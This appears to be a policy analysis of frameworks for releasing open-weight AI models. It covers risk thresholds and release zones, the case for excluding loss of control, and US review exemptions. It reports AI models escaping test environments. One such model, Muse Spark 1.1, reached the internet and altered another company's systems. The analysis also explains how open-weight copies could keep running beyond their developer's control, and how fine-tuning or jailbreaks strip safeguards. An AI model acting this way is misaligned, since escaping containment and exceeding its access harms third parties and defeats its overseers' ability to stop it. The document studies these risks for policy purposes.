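### Lower thresholds and three zones

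Concordia AI and Z.ai judge an open-weight release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where people use the model and under what oversight.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources, and including faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards, including after a well-resourced team has fine-tuned it.
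- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has no formula for this and recommends an overall judgement. The invented example shows why the capability threshold should be lower for open weights. Suppose the limit is 13 units of added harm. If a closed model's safeguards take 30 weeks to evade, the model could cut a novice's work from 100 weeks to about 38 without exceeding the limit. If finding a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed takes one week, that model could cut the work only to about 67 weeks. If screening of DNA orders halved the novice's chance of success, the open-weight figure would fall to about 56 weeks, so stronger defences would permit a more capable release.

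The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for modified copies, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, risks are tolerable only with mitigations, so the developer releases the model in stages, gives access to approved users, or offers the model as a service while considering publication. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

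The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because most of the controls that make a model tolerable there stop working once the weights are public. A yellow model turns green only if tests show that the danger is smaller than the developer feared, or if its safeguards or society's defences improve; some months of restricted access aren't enough. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of their approach. To judge whether the release followed it, an outsider would need to know which zone copies of the model stripped of their safeguards belonged in, and on what evidence.

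### Whether to leave out loss of control

Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control out of the risks they identify. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They exclude it because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than offering the model as a service, and they would add it if such evidence appeared.

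The argument is somewhat persuasive. The most serious known break-ins by agents in 2026 involved closed models, and publishing a model's weights doesn't in itself change how it behaves. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model's internal workings for signs of harmful goals, which providers of closed models seldom allow.

But open-weight models can escape too. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites cybersecurity researchers who say the open-weight Kimi K3 got out of its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's site. Once such a model is public, its developer can't stop the copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that closed and open models escape equally often and do one unit of harm a day until someone stops them. If a developer needs three days to stop its closed model and the average operator of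 an open one needs ten, each escape of the open model does more than three times as much harm. The open model could also do less harm, since someone running a single copy might switch it off faster than OpenAI stopped its agents in July.

Publishing a model's weights also makes it easier for the model to keep running outside its developer's control. A closed model would first have to copy its own weights out, which security measures are meant to prevent, while an open-weight model would only need to download them and find computers to run on.

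The other texts don't support leaving out loss of control either. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Concordia AI and Z.ai themselves adopt red lines that include loss of control. A developer following their approach would have to suspend the release of a model that crossed that line, but would get little help in assessing whether it had. The evidence may justify assuming that open and closed models escape equally often, but it doesn't justify skipping the assessment. For open weights, the developer should also replace any step in its plan that depends on being able to shut the model down.

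### Safeguards in companies' release decisions

OpenAI has used both an inability case and a case that rests on mitigations. It judged that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High, a level of dangerous capability defined in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. That part of its case did not rely on safeguards. OpenAI released the closed GPT-5.5 with its strongest set of safeguards, so a universal jailbreak removes protection OpenAI was relying on.

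Meta will have to make the same distinction if it publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of its closed model Muse Spark 1.1. In August 2026, according to MacCarthy, Meta was planning to do so. During cybersecurity testing, a configuration error by the testing company, Irregular, had let Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it made the model available to the public through a service. Meta could still add safeguards to that service, but a similar discovery about Muse Spark 1.2 would be much less useful after its weights were published.

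The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2 as evidence that developers themselves acknowledge that methods for monitoring published models are undeveloped. A developer that accepts this shouldn't count on finding misuse of downloaded copies when it decides whether to publish a model.

### One standard or two

In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a framework for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026)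 also report an exemption for open models. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had not published the text, so the public can't check the exact terms.

If these accounts are right, the review would miss a closed model that was dangerous in biology but not among the best at hacking. It would also miss Chinese open-weight models. CAISI did test GLM-5.3, but it published its findings too late to affect the release.

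The main argument for an exemption is that open models help competition by letting small companies adapt AI to their own needs without depending on a few large developers. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that they do and opposes a general ban on them. He traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models, and thinks it went too far. He considers publishing weights a business choice that shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. One way to limit the burden is to let smaller companies give less detail in their reports, as the Code does.

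Critics of a single standard argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. This understates the difference between open and closed models, because a developer can inspect fine-tuning data and ban accounts for a closed model, but nobody can do this for a downloaded copy. A better answer is that reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed.

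The disagreement is partly about what "one standard" means. In the invented example, a limit of 13 units of added harm would allow the closed model, which adds 11.7, and stop the open release, which adds 61.0. If reviewers instead tested both models only on how long their safeguards held out against requests through a service, both might pass. An exemption would let the open model through untested. The best single standard is therefore the same limit on harm, with different tests for closed and open models. This would also allow weak open models that could do little damage even after tampering.

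A mandatory review would also need a way to stop a model that failed. Opponents say a ban would stop law-abiding companies while criminals downloaded the weights from abroad. MacCarthy replies that a ban could reach the large download sites and cloud companies, and that governments outlaw many things they can't eliminate. If a ban meant that the novice in the invented example needed five weeks instead of one to find a stripped copy, the open release would add 49.3 units of harm a year instead of 61.0. That is about a fifth less but still far above the limit, so the review would have to happen before publication.

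US law can't easily prevent publication abroad. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China and making access to the US market depend on passing the same safety requirements. Z.ai accepted a short delay for GLM-5.3, but that doesn't show it would have kept the weights private if the model had failed.
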